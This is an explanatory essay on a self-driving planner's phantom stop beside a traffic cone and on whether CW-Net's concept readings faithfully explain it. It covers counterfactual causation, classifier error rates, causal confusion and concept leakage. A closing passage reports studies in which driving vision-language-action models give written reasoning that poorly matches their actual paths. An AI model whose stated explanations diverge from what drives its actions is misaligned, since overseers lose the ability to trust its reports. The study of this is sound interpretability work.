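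Both explanations that involve the cone predict that the car will drive on once the cone is removed, but the car stopped again. That leaves something else at the same place, or a cause outside the concept layer. The something else need not have been a physical object. Tomov attributes the non-existent vehicle to the planner's past training data. The second ASV peak favours something else at that place over a cause outside the concept layer, though this evidence is weaker than the second stop's evidence against the cone.

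CW-Net offered a different explanation from the driver's, and removing the cone showed that the driver's was wrong. The Rundown similarly describes the benefit as helping engineers choose their next test. Kenny told MIT News that "real-time data provides feedback that lets you test the system during deployment".

Anyone who suspected the cone could have thought of moving it without CW-Net's display, and the run would have shown just as clearly that the cone was not needed for the stop. But the team would then have had little idea where to look next. The readings gave them a specific suspicion and a second measurement to compare between the runs.

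### What removing a suspected cause can establish

The test relies on a standard idea in the philosophy of causation, that a cause makes a difference to what happens. David Lewis gave this idea its best-known modern form in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis defined one actual event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. To judge what would have occurred, one considers a situation that lacks the second event but otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one.

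Nobody can repeat the first drive exactly with only the cone removed, so the team used the second drive as the closest substitute they could arrange. The two drives took place at different times, and they probably also differed in exact starting position, sensor noise and anything that people disturbed when they fetched the cone.

Such differences are less of a problem because the car stopped again. If it had driven on, any of them might have been the reason. For the cone to have caused the original stop, an accidental change would have had to create a new cause of stopping at the same place, just when the cone was missing. The case of the parked cars is weaker in this respect, because moving the car by hand changed its distance from everything nearby, not only from the parked cars.

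Still, an event can cause another without the second depending on it in Lewis's sense. The encyclopedia gives an example of what philosophers call preemption. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One shoots, and the other, seeing this, holds fire. The first assassin's shot plainly caused the death, but the dictator would have died without it because the second assassin would have fired.

Something similar could have happened on the test site. Perhaps the cone caused the stop in the first run, but something else would have stopped the car without it, and did so when the cone was gone. The removal test alone can't rule this out.

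Lewis dealt with the assassins by looking at the steps between each assassin and the death. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's action, and the death depends on that bullet, so a chain connects the action to the death. No such chain connects the assassin who held fire to the death. For the car, the ASV reading and the speed give a partial record of the steps leading to each stop. If the cone had caused one stop and something else had caused the other, ASV would probably have risen at a different point, or the car would have slowed differently. Similar curves therefore make it less plausible that the cause changed.

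The curves are less helpful if two causes acted together in the first run and either would have been enough, which is called overdetermination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ASV normally has a logit of −3 on this stretch, and that the cone and some other feature each add 8. The display would show 5% with neither, 99% with one and 100% with both. Removing the cone would halve the total increase in the logit but lower the reading by only about one percentage point. If the real peaks were close to 100%, the cone could have contributed to the first one even if the two peaks looked almost the same.

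This possibility doesn't make the driver's explanation correct, since the car would still have stopped without the cone. But it makes "the cone was not necessary" a safer conclusion than "the cone had no effect".

### How alike the two runs were

Two drives over the same road never match moment for moment. The car may start a little later or brake a little more gently, and a direct comparison would then count the delay as a difference in behaviour. Kenny and colleagues therefore used time-warping, which lines up two curves whose timing differs, and measured the remaining difference as an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between paired values. A smaller distance means the curves are more alike.

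A common way of combining the two is

$$d(x,y) = \min_{\pi} \sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} (x_i - y_j)^2}$$

where *x* and *y* are the two series of readings and π is a way of pairing them up. Every reading must have at least one partner in the other series, and the pairing can stretch or compress time but never run backwards. The minimum means that the method uses whichever permitted pairing gives the smallest distance.

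Suppose a car's speed in metres per second at four successive time steps is 5, 5, 3, 0 in the first run and 5, 3, 0, 0 in the second. Compared step by step, the speeds differ by 0, 2, 3 and 0, which gives a distance of √13, or about 3.6. Time-warping can pair the second run's single 5 with both 5s in the first, match the 3s, and pair the first run's single 0 with both 0s in the second. The distance then falls to zero, because the car made the same stop in both runs, one time step earlier in the second.

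Kenny and colleagues report a distance of 1.12 in ASV and 1.6 in speed between the runs with and without the cone. The average distance for random events was above 200.

The direction of this result is clear, but its size is hard to interpret. If ASV runs from 0 to 1, no pair of readings can differ by more than 1. With the formula above, a distance of 200 would then require more than 40,000 pairs, or over an hour of recordings at ten readings a second. The figure for random events therefore probably reflects speeds, readings in percentages or a different way of adding up the differences. The scale also matters for the small distances. In a comparison with 100 pairs, an ASV distance of 1.12 would mean a typical gap of 11 percentage points if the readings ran from 0 to 1, but about a tenth of a percentage point if they ran from 0 to 100. Either gap is consistent with the runs looking alike,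 but the second would be a far closer match.

Random events are also a weak baseline. One might be a turn and another a stretch of steady driving, so they are unlikely to resemble each other as closely as two stops do. Time-warping widens the gap because it removes differences in how long the braking took, so a two-second stop and a six-second stop from the same speed can come out nearly identical.

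The distance of 1.6 in speed therefore adds little to what the people in the car had already seen, which was that the car stopped both times. It also doesn't measure where the car stopped, because a curve of speed over time doesn't include positions. The researchers observed separately that the car stopped at the same place.

The ASV distance is more informative because the car could have stopped the second time with a low ASV reading, which would have cast doubt on the researchers' hypothesis. But time-warping may still hide a difference in timing. If the researchers aligned the ASV curves separately from the speed curves, a peak three seconds before standstill could count as a close match for one half a second before it.

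Ordinary passes over the same stretch would have made a better comparison than random events. For instance, a person could have driven the car through the spot with CW-Net running, to show the ASV reading there when the car doesn't stop. A high reading on those passes too would have suggested that the peak came from the place itself, and a low one that it had something to do with stopping. Unrelated stops from elsewhere on the site would also have helped show how far apart two stops usually are on this measure.

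### ASV and falling speed

Kenny and colleagues also looked beyond the cone. Across their tests, ASV readings above 0.5, or 50%, went with falling speed.

This makes it less likely that the peak beside the cone was a coincidence. If ASV had often been high while the car held its speed or accelerated, another high reading before a stop would have meant little.

But the same finding weakens the repeated peak as evidence against a cause outside the concept layer. If ASV is generally high when the car slows down, it should peak again at a second stop, whatever caused that stop.

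The link could arise in three ways. A high ASV reading may raise the reward for slower paths, as CW-Net's design allows. Slowing could also raise the ASV reading. People usually slow down as they approach a stopped vehicle, so many of the training examples labeled ASV must show a slowing car, and the classifier may have learned to treat slowing as a sign that a stopped vehicle is near. Finally, some feature of the scene could both raise ASV and make slower paths score higher through the other concepts.

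Lewis's theory holds the past fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. So with a common cause of this last kind, we can't argue that the stop depends on the ASV peak because without the peak there would have been no such feature, and without the feature the car would have driven on. To find out whether the stop depends on the peak, we have to imagine the same scene with the same feature and change only the ASV reading. Nobody can do that by moving objects on the road, so it takes a test on the concept layer itself.

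The order of events can partly test whether the car's slowing caused ASV to rise. If ASV began to rise before the speed began to fall, slowing can't explain the start of the rise, although a common cause still could. A peak shortly before the car stopped is not enough to show this, because the car may already have been braking. For example, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 5 metres per second takes two and a half seconds to stop. If ASV peaked one second before standstill, the car had already been braking for a second and a half.

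### How many runs, and which cones

The preprint describes the stops as reliable but does not report how many runs were made with or without the cone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car would stop on 2% of its passes over an ordinary empty stretch of road. If the cone were the only cause of the stops on this stretch, the car would have had only a 2% chance of stopping with the cone removed. So a stop on even one run without the cone is strong evidence that the cone was not the sole cause.

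Suppose the car would stop at this place 60% of the time without the cone and 95% of the time with it. The cone would then make a difference, but the car would still probably stop in a single run without it. Five stops in five runs without the cone would be much less likely, with a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Lewis extended the theory to cover such cases by allowing that one event can depend causally on another if the first would have had a much lower chance of happening without the second. To show that the cone had no influence of this kind, the team would need enough runs with and without it to compare the stopping rates.

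The preprint also reports no test with a cone placed elsewhere, so a driver might still believe that this car stops for cones in general. The removal test covers only one stop at one place. Its result would have been the same even if the planner also tended to stop for cones on other roads, because the cause at this spot was enough to stop the car without a cone.

One way to test the broader belief is to put the same cone on a stretch of road where the car normally doesn't stop. If the car kept going, the driver could stop worrying about cones of that kind, at least in similar surroundings. If it stopped, the team would have found a second fault, and the high ASV reading might have appeared there too. A safety driver who knew only that the car had stopped without the cone would have good reason to expect trouble at that place, but couldn't infer from this how the car would respond to other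 cones.

The same method could narrow down the possible causes that remained after the cone was removed. The team could start the car from a different point, send it past in the other direction or change the planned route, and see which change prevented the stop. A successful repair would also be evidence of the cause, provided that it changed one thing at a time. Tomov writes that CW-Net's explanation helped the researchers to "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but does not describe what they changed.

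## The stopped vehicle that was not there

Kenny and colleagues think the planner matched the scene beside the cone to training scenes labelled ASV, which favour stopping. If they are right, the planner need not have represented any particular vehicle. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle "based on its past training data", which sounds as if it represented a vehicle with a shape and a place on the road.

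### False detection and false resemblance

A false detection starts in perception, and the dashboard map shows the non-existent vehicle at a definite place. A false resemblance starts later, after perception has correctly described an empty lane, when the encoders give that lane an embedding much like those of scenes with a vehicle in the way. CW-Net's classifier *C* then gives ASV a high probability. That probability has no position or size attached, so the imaginary vehicle has no location on the road. "A stopped vehicle that did not exist" is shorthand for a scene that the network processed as if the car were approaching a stopped vehicle.

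The difference matters for repairs because a better object detector would not fix a false resemblance. *CausalVAD* (2026), an analysis of a driving network called VAD, also distinguishes classification errors in perception from misleading correlations in planning. VAD's planner bases its decision on the other road users and the map. The two are correlated in the recordings, so it is hard for the network to learn the separate effect of each. For example, if stopped vehicles mostly occur on one kind of lane, a planner may learn to treat the lane itself as a reason to slow down.

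Kenny and colleagues put the fault in the planner, but they do not report what perception had detected at that spot, which they did report for the cyclist. The three people in the car would probably have noticed a false vehicle on the map, so it is more likely that the scene falsely resembled one with a stopped vehicle. The preprint does not state this explicitly.

### How often a high ASV reading is wrong

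Kenny and colleagues measured how well *C* recognises each concept on data kept out of training. For ASV, they report an accuracy of 0.55, a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.33.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, so when *C* indicated an approach to a stopped vehicle, there was one in only 20% of cases. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and *C* found 89% of the approaches to stopped vehicles. F1 is low if either precision *P* or recall *R* is low:

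$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.20 \times 0.89}{0.20 + 0.89} \approx 0.33$$

These scores are enough to work out two figures that the preprint does not give: how common real ASV cases were, and how often *C* gave a false alarm. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the car really was approaching a stopped vehicle. *C* missed 11% of these, or 0.11*p*. It found 0.89*p*, and since these correct answers made up a fifth of all its positive answers, the other four fifths came to 3.56*p*. An accuracy of 0.55 means that the two kinds of error add up to 0.45:

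$$0.11p + 3.56p = 0.45 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.12$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{3.56p}{1-p} \approx 0.50$$

So about 12% of the cases were actual positives, and *C* wrongly gave a positive answer in about half of the others. These estimates are derived from rounded figures and assume that all four scores come from the same cases and the same cut-off, presumably a reading of 50%. Rounding makes little difference because *p*, the share of actual positives, could only lie between 11.7% and 12.8%, and the false-alarm rate stays within about a percentage point of 50%.

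For 1,000 typical cases, the result looks like this:

| | High ASV reading | Low ASV reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a stopped vehicle | 109 | 14 | 123 |
| Not approaching one | 436 | 441 | 877 |
| Total | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |

The 12% is plausible, since 8.4% of the 11-second scenarios in the Las Vegas recordings that Phan-Minh and colleagues used for DriveIRL had an ASV tag. The tag applied if the car was moving towards a stopped vehicle ahead and came within 10 metres of it. CW-Net may define ASV differently, as it does closeness to another vehicle. Its label for closeness uses a distance of 3 metres, while DriveIRL's tag used a time gap of less than 1.7 seconds.

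A high ASV reading is therefore weak evidence of a stopped vehicle, raising the probability from a base rate of 12% to only 20%. A low reading is more informative, because it cuts the probability to about 3%. A program that never reported a stopped vehicle would be useless, but its accuracy would be 88%, far higher than *C*'s 55%.

MIT News writes that the large training dataset enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. That may be true of the published version or of other concepts, but it is not true of ASV in the preprint.

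The people in the car, however, could see the road through the windscreen. The ASV reading was useful to them because *C* computes it from the planner's own embedding, so a high reading when the lane is visibly empty is a clue about the software. It can be a good clue even if the same reading would be a terrible way to detect vehicles.

How good a clue the ASV reading is depends on how unusual it was. If ASV exceeds 50% in half of all scenes without a stopped vehicle, a reading just above 50% beside the cone would be unremarkable. Most readings above 50% in such scenes can't lead to a needless stop, since the planner kept up well with the human drivers in simulated lane-following. ASV peaked at the cone, but the held-out scores treat readings of 51% and 99% the same. It would help to know how often ASV was right at each level, and how high it usually went on the test site when the car drove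 on normally.

### The planner or the classifier

The false resemblance could have arisen in the frozen planner or in *C*, which the researchers trained afterwards. If the planner's embedding failed to distinguish the empty stretch from an approach to a stopped vehicle, CW-Net exposed an existing fault. If the embedding did distinguish them but *C* did not, the explanation method introduced the fault. That fault could even have helped cause the stop, because the new reward layer received only *C*'s outputs.

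Kenny and colleagues argue that a low concept score is useful because it probably exposes a weakness in the planner. For ASV, this argument has some support, because two other explanations look weak. The first is that *C* had too few examples. If 12% of the 500,000 recorded moments were real cases, it had roughly 60,000, although many must have come from the same few seconds of driving. The second is that the planner lacked the necessary input. It did lack suitable features for cyclists, but it received the position and speed of every detected vehicle, and a simple rule could work out DriveIRL's ASV tag from those. So either the encoders lost the information or *C* failed to extract it.

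But the scores also suggest that something went wrong in training *C*. A classifier that learns just to match labels should give a probability above 50% only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The extra weight on difficult examples pulls probabilities towards 50%, but shouldn't push them past it. Yet ASV's positive predictions were wrong four times out of five. Either *C* performed poorly on data it had not trained on, or something other than the labels was raising the readings.

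One possible cause of the false alarms is the trajectory loss, which rewards copying the original planner and has six times the weight of the ASV labels. Training can make copying easier by raising the ASV output whenever the original planner tends to slow down, whether or not there is a vehicle ahead. Giving rare labels extra weight would also produce many false alarms, and the four scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

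If the trajectory loss did have this effect, the name "Approaching stopped vehicle" would be partly wrong, because the output would also indicate that a slow path is likely to win. The peak beside the cone would still reflect the planner's behaviour, but it would be weaker evidence that the planner's reason involved vehicles.

An engineer could investigate this without driving the car again by training a new classifier on the same frozen embeddings with the ASV labels alone. If its precision rose far above 0.20 at a similar recall, the embeddings would contain the distinction, and much of the low precision would be due to *C*. The engineer could then apply the new classifier to the recorded runs at the cone. If it also gave a high ASV reading there, that would be much better evidence that the confusion was in the planner.

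### How a planner learns to stop for the wrong reason

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the best-known statement of the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They imagine a network that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and gives little weight to a pedestrian in the road. On a real road it fails, because the light won't come on until the network has braked. With the dashboard covered, the same network would have had to learn when to brake from the pedestrian.

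Engineers usually test a trained network on recordings that they kept out of training, but this test does not catch the mistake because the light predicts braking just as well in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the video game Pong by adding a small number to the screen that showed the player's previous action. The network that saw this number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings, but scored worse when it played.

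They also cite an earlier experiment with a simulated car in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions did better on held-out data than one that did not, but when driving, it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find which subset gave the best results, either by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Others have tried more specific remedies. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes ChauffeurNet, a driving network whose developers randomly hid the car's past motion during training, and RAD, which learns by driving in a simulator with rewards meant to teach it real causes.

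The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reviews several forms of it, including "copycat" networks that learn to repeat their previous action, and calls them all a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Except for repeatedly asking a human expert, which is expensive, each remedy so far has been made for one form, and nobody has shown that it works on another. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some attribute the failures to feedback, in which a network's small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

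The brake-light and past-action examples involve the driver's own behaviour. A cue can also be a feature of the place, which is closer to what happened at the cone. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planner that learns to slow down near a particular building facade or roadside object because the human drivers often slowed down there.

The researchers built a simple artificial planner with a deliberate flaw of this kind, so that it braked for mailboxes beside the road and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. In the most extreme scene, three irrelevant objects made it plan to travel only 23.0 metres. When the researchers hid these objects, it planned to travel 35.9 metres along the same clear lane.

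The researchers then examined SparseDrive, a publicly available planner trained on real driving, on 81 recorded moments. Removing a relevant road user changed its plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as removing an irrelevant one. But in some scenes, removing an irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as removing a relevant one. A planner can therefore be sensible on average and still respond to the wrong thing at a particular place, as we would expect if a false cue kept causing a car to stop at the same spot.

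### The missing cue

Nobody has shown which cue, if any, acted beside the cone. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why a scene resembles ASV.

One possibility is the layout of the lane, which would be the same on every run. Another is a real vehicle parked off to the side, which perception could have detected correctly but the planner could have treated as an obstacle. That would look normal on the dashboard map.

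The car's own speed is a third candidate. Phan-Minh and colleagues collected their data in the centre of Las Vegas, where heavy traffic often kept the car slow or stationary. A slow car in such recordings usually has other vehicles around it, whereas a car on a test site may be slow merely because the site is small. If the planner in the cone case learned from similar recordings, it may have treated low speed as a sign of traffic ahead, and braking would then have strengthened that sign. This could cause needless stops, but it would explain repeated stops at the same place only if the car reached that place at about the same speed each time.

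The planner may never have received the cone as an object. Phan-Minh and colleagues give cars, cyclists and pedestrians as examples of the road users in DriveIRL's input, and their annotations cover the same three groups. If the later planner's input was limited to these groups, the cone could have affected it only indirectly, for instance if the perception system mistook the cone for something else.

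Guo and colleagues' method suggests how to narrow down the candidates. They leave the trained planner as it is, delete one object at a time from its internal description of a scene, and measure how far the plan moves:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q, e) \rVert_2$$

Here *Q* is the set of detected objects, *e* is the state of the car, *f* is the planner, and the second term is its plan without object *i*. A large *r*ᵢ means the plan depends heavily on that object. Motional could run the same calculation on the recorded approach to the cone and track changes in ASV as well as the plan. It could also change inputs that are hard to remove on a real road, such as a piece of lane in the map or the car's speed. The preprint reports no test of this kind for the cone.

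A strong influence isn't necessarily a fault, because a planner should respond strongly to a vehicle in its path. When Guo and colleagues flagged objects in their artificial scenes by influence alone, only 34% of the flagged objects were false cues. They raised this to 95% by also checking whether each object could physically matter, given its position, its movement and the time to a possible collision. That check would be easy on the empty stretch beside the cone, where nothing gave the car a good reason to stop, so any object whose removal let the car drive on would be a false cue. Removing one object at a time could still miss two cues that were each enough to stop the car.

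Tomov did not describe Motional's eventual repair, which would have been another clue to the cause. Adding training examples from empty test sites would suggest a different cause than changing the trajectory generator would.

Motional has since developed another planner, which Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *TreeIRL*. Most of the paths that DriveIRL's trajectory generator produced braked or accelerated too much for the situation. The new planner replaces that generator with a search that simulates the consequences of different actions. The search largely determines whether the car stops, slows down or speeds up, and the learned scorer picks the most human-like way to do it. On an empty road, a scorer that wrongly favoured stopping would therefore have fewer stopping paths to choose from.

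The new scorer also learned from 1,360 hours of human driving, 17 times as much as the planner in the cone case. More recordings help only if they break the false connection, for example by showing people driving normally past the same cue. Tomov's article on the cone doesn't mention the newer planner, so it is unclear whether either change contributed to the repair.

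## Whether the concept caused the stop

Kenny and colleagues base their argument that ASV caused the stop on CW-Net's design as well as on the runs with and without the cone. The reward layer *R′* receives only the eight concept outputs, so a stopping path could have outscored a moving one beside the cone only if the two paths differed in at least one of those outputs. This follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't need a road test.

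The parallel version of CW-Net provides no assurance that the concept caused the stop, because its readings play no part in choosing the car's path. Kenny was referring to the main design when he told MIT News that its causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The design guarantees only that the eight outputs together determine the choice among the paths the trajectory generator supplied. It doesn't guarantee that ASV in particular caused the stop, or that the output called ASV carries information only about stopped vehicles.

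### What else an output can carry

If *C* gave *R′* only a yes or no for each concept, *R′* would have to rank 146 candidates using at most 48 different combinations. There are three options for direction, two for speed, and two for each of ASV, "Intersection" and "Close to another vehicle", which makes 3 × 2 × 2³ = 48. On a clear, straight road, most of the moving candidates would have the same combination, and *R′* could not distinguish a path at walking pace from one at normal speed.

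Yet the wrapped planner reproduced the original's choice about 94% of the time. *R′* must therefore use small differences in the outputs, such as a "stopped" logit of −2.1 for one path and −2.3 for another. Some of these differences may fit the concept's name, since a path that creeps forward is closer to stopping than a faster one, but others may be unrelated to stopping.

Researchers call this second kind of information "leakage". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it as information about the final answer that passes through the concept layer even though the concept labels don't contain it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that had to identify someone as male and encoded the name of a basketball team in its output for "young". Leakage like this is hard to notice because the final answers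 remain correct.

Information in a network's outputs that goes beyond the concepts can account for most of its success. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained a network to name the shape of an object in a picture, using concepts that described other features of the scene. The network recognised every concept correctly and named the right shape 99.9% of the time. The researchers then added a penalty to remove the extra information from the outputs. The network still recognised every concept, but its accuracy on shapes fell to 24.9%.

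*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) identifies several conditions that encourage leakage, and at least two apply to CW-Net. One is having too few concepts for the task. None of CW-Net's eight concepts covers cones, pedestrians or the speed of a moving car. Another is an output that can hold more information than its label. The ASV label is a yes or no, but *R′* receives a logit, which can take any value.

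Parisini and colleagues compared two networks on a small artificial task. One passed probabilities to its final layer and the other passed logits. Both got about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the final answers right. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should not have reduced accuracy. The network with probabilities did as well as a final layer trained on the correct concepts, but the network with logits did 30 percentage points worse because its final layer depended on something in the logits besides the concepts.

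The best reply is *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which argues that some leakage is benign. Few real tasks have a complete list of concepts, so a network without leakage will often be inaccurate, and its concepts can't fully explain the task. A partial explanation is still useful if the network uses the named concepts sensibly.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this with a network that identified bird species from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed outputs. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a network restricted to the named concepts, and both recognised those concepts about equally well. The two networks also relied on similar inputs. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species, while two restricted networks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5.

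This good result depended on an extra training step that taught the network to answer correctly when all the named concepts were set to their correct values. Without that step, the overlap fell to 2.0. Jointly trained networks that use logits, as CW-Net does, also responded poorly to corrected concepts when the list of concepts was incomplete, until Espinosa Zarlenga added the step. The training loss in Kenny and colleagues' preprint has no term for this. Leakage in CW-Net is therefore likely, and there is no particular reason to assume it is the benign kind.

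*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by giving each training example another example's concept labels, retraining the network and measuring its accuracy. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, so leakage isn't inevitable. Motional could shuffle CW-Net's labels in the same way. If the retrained version still matched the original planner 94% of the time, the eight outputs could carry enough information to copy the planner whatever their names meant. The 94% would then be worthless as evidence that the names are accurate, though the test wouldn't show how much of that capacity the real CW-Net uses.

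### A reading that describes the path

The display shows only the winning candidate's ASV reading, and *C* may give a stopping path a high reading simply because it stops.

In the earlier invented example, the reward was highest when STOPPED and ASV matched. Suppose the road is clear and ASV depends only on the candidate path, with readings of 0.1 for "carry on", 0.4 for "slow" and 0.9 for "stop". The STOPPED readings are the same, so every reward is 1.0 and ASV doesn't favour any candidate. If another concept then leads the car to choose "stop", the display will show ASV at 90%, and the driver will naturally mistake it for the reason.

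Now suppose ASV depends only on the road and is 0.8 for all three candidates. The rewards become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and "stop" has the highest reward because of ASV. The display shows 80%, less than in the case where ASV made no difference.

A reading shared by every candidate can change the candidates' order only because *R′* combines concepts. If *R′* just added up weighted outputs, a shared ASV reading would change every reward by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

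In the researchers' favour, the ASV label describes a situation on the road, not a path. If every candidate from a recorded moment had the same label, training on those labels would have taught *C* to ignore the path. But *R′* can only distinguish candidates for which *C*'s outputs differ, so the trajectory loss rewards *C* for making its outputs depend on the path.

An engineer could check this by listing the ASV readings for all 146 candidate paths just before the car began to brake. If the readings were high for both moving and stopping paths, the road caused the peak on the display. If they were high only for stopping paths, the peak may have done little more than reflect the path already chosen.

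### The planner that CW-Net imitates

CW-Net learned to choose what the original planner chose, but its training never compared how the two reached their choices. For example, the original reward layer *R* might have favoured stopping because of the lane's layout. CW-Net has no concept for lane layout, so training could have taught *C* to raise ASV on such lanes. Both planners would then stop in the same place, but only CW-Net would stop because of ASV.

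The 94% agreement doesn't rule this out. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies bottlenecks that researchers add to an already trained network, as in CW-Net, and finds that accurate final answers don't show that the concept layer extracts meaningful concepts.

This hardly matters to the safety driver, who had to anticipate what the wrapped planner would do. It matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the original planner, because a fault in *C* or *R′* would exist only in the wrapped version.

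To compare why the planners make the choices they do, an engineer could alter the recorded scenes by deleting a parked car, shifting a lane edge or changing the test car's speed, then check whether both planners' choices change together. If the planners agreed as often on altered scenes as on ordinary ones, it would be more likely that they respond to the same things.

### The fourth case

Even if ASV did cause the stop, it may have been present for a bad reason, and that earlier fault would be the one to repair. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which analyzed the concepts inside other driving models, found that learned correlations without a causal basis frequently affected the models' choice of path.

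The trajectory generator is a special problem because it supplies the paths that *E* encodes, so it can affect the ASV readings as well as limit what *R′* can choose.

Kenny and colleagues came across such a case. The car made another phantom stop, and the ASV reading was high, as it was beside the cone, but the trajectory generator turned out to have caused the stop. Participants in the online study who saw the ASV explanation still shifted towards that explanation. The researchers did not include this case among the three they present.

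One reason to omit this stop is that CW-Net explains how the planner chooses among candidates, and the generator runs before that choice. But the omitted stop is also the closest available comparison for the stop at the cone. In both cases the car stopped needlessly and ASV was high, yet the researchers blamed different parts of the software. An engineer therefore can't tell which part to repair from a high ASV reading before a needless stop. The participants' response also shows that people can find the explanation convincing even when it points them away from the faulty component.

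The researchers also attribute raised ASV readings on the large test track to the generator, so its effect on ASV wasn't limited to a single stop. The generator could have raised these readings without any leakage or confusion over vehicles. If it produced paths that were too short or too slow, *E* would encode a car that was slowing down, and *C* might give a high ASV reading for that reason alone.

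The generator could also explain the stop at the cone, and removing the cone doesn't rule this out. A generator that draws its paths from the route and the car's own state could make the same mistake at the same place on the second run, and ASV would peak again. Ruling out the generator would require finding a reasonable moving path among the candidates there and showing that *R′* ranked it below a stop.

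### The test that would decide

The most direct test of ASV's role is to change it and leave everything else alone. In the invented example, this means setting ASV to 0.1 for every candidate and calculating the rewards again:

| Candidate | STOPPED | Reward with the original ASV | Reward with ASV at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

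The car now chooses "carry on", so its original choice to stop depended on ASV. If the generator had produced only "stop", the reward for stopping would still have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2, but the car would have stopped anyway because it had no other option. With the real *R′*, the car might also still choose to stop even though good moving paths were available, and the cause would then lie in the other seven outputs.

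Motional could do this with the recorded approach to the cone, without another drive. The calculation should start before the car begins to brake, because once the car is slow, other outputs may also favour stopping. It should also continue in simulation from each new choice, because changing only one decision out of thirty might have no visible effect, even if changing all of them could take the car past the cone.

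Choosing a "low" ASV value takes some care, because an extreme logit could produce rewards unlike any that *R′* gave in training. Almudévar and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to use the 5th percentile of an output's observed values for an absent concept and the 95th percentile for a present one. Changing each of the other concepts by a similar amount would show whether the stop was especially sensitive to ASV or almost any change would have prevented it.

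*Prism* (2026) describes similar tests on a program that plays the board game Go by assigning a concept to each position and choosing a move from it. In 500 positions, the researchers replaced the concept with each of five alternatives and counted how often the move changed. In another test, they had the program play random moves whenever a particular concept came up. Although every move had to pass through a concept, some concepts mattered far more than others. Playing random moves for one concept reduced the program's win rate from 100% to 51.8%, while for 60 others the drop was less than 5 percentage points.

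A positive result for ASV would not rule out leakage. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, changing an output also changes any other information it carries. If the car drove on when ASV was set to a low value, the stop would have depended on the ASV output, but it might not have depended on any resemblance to a stopped vehicle. To check whether the output's name is accurate, the engineer would also need to know what makes the output rise.

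The 2024 preprint reports no such intervention on the stop at the cone. MIT News and Tomov don't mention one in their accounts of the published paper, though the paper itself may include one.

### Explanations in words

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, explain their decisions in sentences. They take in camera images, write a short piece of reasoning and then produce a path. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may not be accurate. Recent experiments support that doubt.

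In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four such models and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, so that changes in wording alone wouldn't count. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning. Even so, rewriting its stated decision moved the path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. When its text described a move to the left or right, the path went to that side in only 71 of 155 scenes.

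Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. But its path changed more when the researchers deleted its explanation or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they altered the explanation's meaning. An explanation can therefore match the driving very well even if its content has little effect. Similarly, the finding that high ASV readings went with falling speed does not by itself show that the concept caused the car to slow.

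In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. They asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. Across the models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy in predicting the car's path.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, describe almost the reverse of the stop at the cone. They placed a stationary obstacle in the lane in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5, and 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The model had not missed the obstacle, because a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal representation. But the planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written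 explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%. The planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. (Turning the vehicle also changed the camera images, so this was not a test of the text alone.)

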